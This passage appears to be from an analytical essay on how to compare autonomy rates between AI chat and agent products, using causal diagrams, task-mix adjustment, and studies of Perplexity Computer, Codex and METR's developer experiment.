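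| Steps in task | Value | Cost with chat | Cost with agent | Chat only | Chat and agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 19 | not attempted | done with chat |
| 2 | 50 | 35 | 20 | done with chat | done with agent |
| 3 | 70 | 52 | 21 | done with chat | done with agent |
| 10 | 200 | 171 | 28 | not attempted | done with agent |

With chat alone, the person's best choice is the two middle tasks, which use the whole budget. With both products, the person can complete all four tasks within the same 87 units. The agent takes 15 steps, 10 of them on the task that was out of reach with chat alone. Adjusting to the old task mix would give that task no weight and leave two thirds of the agent's steps out of the comparison.

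Yang and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the effect. They have no data on what tasks are worth to people, so they can't test the model's predictions about value. Instead, they tested whether people use the two products for different work by comparing one Computer query and one Search query from each of 5,000 people. Half of the Computer queries asked for something new, such as a report or a program, compared with 26% of the Search queries. 23% of the Computer queries involved an O\*NET task that appeared in none of the Search queries.

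That 23% probably overstates how much is new. O\*NET lists almost 19,000 of these tasks, and 5,000 Search queries with an average of 2.4 tasks each can't cover them all. A second batch of Search queries would also contain some tasks missing from the first, and counting them would give a baseline. When Yang and colleagues used O\*NET's 332 broader activities instead, fewer than 1% of Computer queries involved one that didn't appear in the Search queries.

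A task missing from Search may also be something the person used to do by hand. The study's interviews with 25 Computer users are more direct evidence that people took on new kinds of work, since some described building software without a technical background or preparing legal work without legal training. But these were active users recalling their own successes.

Other evidence is mixed. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's Codex at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. The number of Codex users grew more than fivefold over the same period, so newcomers with bigger jobs could account for some of the rise. Johnston and colleagues also cite a field experiment in which an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved workers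 time, but there was little evidence that it changed which tasks they did. An agent that can build a website might have a larger effect than a tool that helps with email.

### Two causal diagrams for the same table

To decide whether to adjust for task mix, an analyst can draw what Pearl calls a causal diagram, in which each arrow points from a cause to its effect.

Suppose that developers already have their quick edits and large refactors before they choose between products A and B. The kind of job affects which product they choose, because they send refactors to B, and it also affects autonomy. The analyst wants to measure the product's own effect on autonomy, but the two products' autonomy rates can differ just because they receive different jobs. Adjusting for the kind of job removes this source of difference.

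Suppose instead that a company gives each developer one of the products. Developers with B start on large refactors that would otherwise have waited for years, because B can handle them. The product now affects the kind of job, which in turn affects autonomy. Adjusting for the kind of job would therefore remove part of B's effect.

Pearl's back-door criterion covers both cases. The analyst should adjust for factors that the product doesn't affect and that block every misleading route, meaning any that starts with an arrow into the product. For agents, this usually means adjusting for things that influence both the choice of product and autonomy, but not for anything the product causes.

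In the invented example, A's autonomy rate is 70% and B's is 50%, although B is 10 points ahead on each kind of job. The effect of switching from A to B depends on why the two products are used for different mixes of jobs, which the table doesn't show. If developers chose a product to suit the jobs they already had, moving those jobs from A to B would raise the autonomy rate by 10 points. If the product determined which jobs they took on, and the two groups of developers were otherwise alike, giving everyone B instead of A would lower the rate by 20 points.

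B could still be the right choice even with a fall of 20 points. If a large refactor is ten times as much work as a quick edit, A does the equivalent of 1,240 quick edits unattended, and B does the equivalent of 3,380.

Both explanations are probably partly true. Some refactors were already planned before anyone chose a product, and others happen only because B exists. An analyst could adjust for each developer's backlog of planned work, recorded before the choice. That would correct for developers sending their existing refactors to B but keep the effect of the refactors that B makes possible. A similar question applies to the third of Claude Code's lead over chat and Cowork that came from a different mix of outputs. If Claude Code leads people to build apps they would never have tried in chat, some of that third is an effect of the product.

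Yang and colleagues follow the rule in one analysis but not in another. They estimated how Computer affects the use of Search by comparing about 62,000 people who adopted Computer with a similar number who didn't, matched on subscription plan, main search topic and earlier search activity. Computer can't have changed any of these, because they date from before adoption. Adopters went on to make about one more Search query a day than the comparison group would suggest, though a busy month at work could still lead someone both to try Computer and to search more. In the other analysis, the researchers kept only Computer sessions that used a tool for carrying out work, and Computer itself influences whether a session uses one.

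Adjusting for a factor that comes before the choice of product isn't always safe either. Suppose that a team joins a company's pilot program if it is keen on B or if its code has unusually good tests, and that good tests make it easier to leave an agent alone. Teams in the pilot that aren't keen on B must then have good tests. If an analyst looks only at the pilot, A's users will tend to have better-tested code, so A will look more autonomous than it is. Pearl gives a simpler example with two coins. The tosses are independent, but if at least one coin is known to have landed tails and the first landed heads, the second must have landed tails.

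### Which statistic answers which question

The different figures for A and B answer different questions:

| Question | Statistic | Answer for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| How much work happens without supervision? | Crude totals and rates | 700 of A's 1,000 sessions and 500 of B's |
| How much freedom does the same task get on each product? | Standardized or matched rates | B leads by 10 points |
| What does giving people the product change overall? | Crude rates after random assignment of users | B lowers the rate by 20 points, if it causes the whole difference in mix |

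Someone comparing the products on the same task has good reason to adjust for task mix, even if the product affects the mix. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Men were more likely to get in overall because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Researchers found no bias towards men in any individual department. An applicant's gender may well have influenced the choice of department, but adjusting for department still makes sense if the question is whether departments treated men and women alike.

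To find out what a product changes overall, a company could assign it to users at random. The two groups would start with similar skills and backlogs, so any later difference in task mix would be an effect of the product or chance. The analyst should compare the crude rates without adjusting for task mix, because adjusting would bring back a problem that random assignment had removed. For example, people with A might attempt only the easiest refactors. A's 30% would then overstate its performance on refactors, and B's lead on the same refactor would be more than 10 points.

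A fair test on the same tasks must randomly assign tasks instead of users, and people have to commit to the tasks before they know which tool they will get. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers, randomly deciding whether they could use AI on each task they submitted. But according to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*, 30% to 50% of participants reported holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

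METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers who had also taken part in its earlier study, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. It warned that the true speedup could be much higher for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment. Random assignment kept the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submitted, but AI had already influenced which tasks they submitted.

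### The case for crude rates

For some purposes, the crude figures are better than adjusted ones. If a company worries that an agent will delete files or send a payment to the wrong account, its risk depends on how many deletions and payments the agent makes unsupervised. That risk could grow as people moved more of their payments to the agent, even if the standardized rate stayed level.

Crude figures also include tasks that matching has to drop because they have no counterpart on another product or in an earlier period. They don't depend on a choice of standard mix, a list of task types or a similarity threshold, so an analyst has fewer ways to influence the result.

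Totals matter as much as rates. If B's users ran 2,000 sessions instead of 1,000 and half of them finished unattended, B would have 1,000 unattended sessions to A's 700, despite its lower rate. Perplexity's data show how quickly the volume can change. By May 27, the total number of Computer queries since launch was 84 times the number in the first week. The period covers about 13 weeks, so the average week had more than six times as many queries as the first. If the average running time per query didn't change, the total running time grew just as fast, and a comparison of matched pairs wouldn't show it. (Yang and colleagues publish only the growth, so outsiders can't calculate how many hours Computer runs.)

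A company can serve all these purposes by publishing, for each kind of task, the number of sessions and the number that finished unattended. Readers can add up the counts to get the crude rate or apply whatever standard mix suits them, but they can't recover the crude rate from a standardized rate alone.
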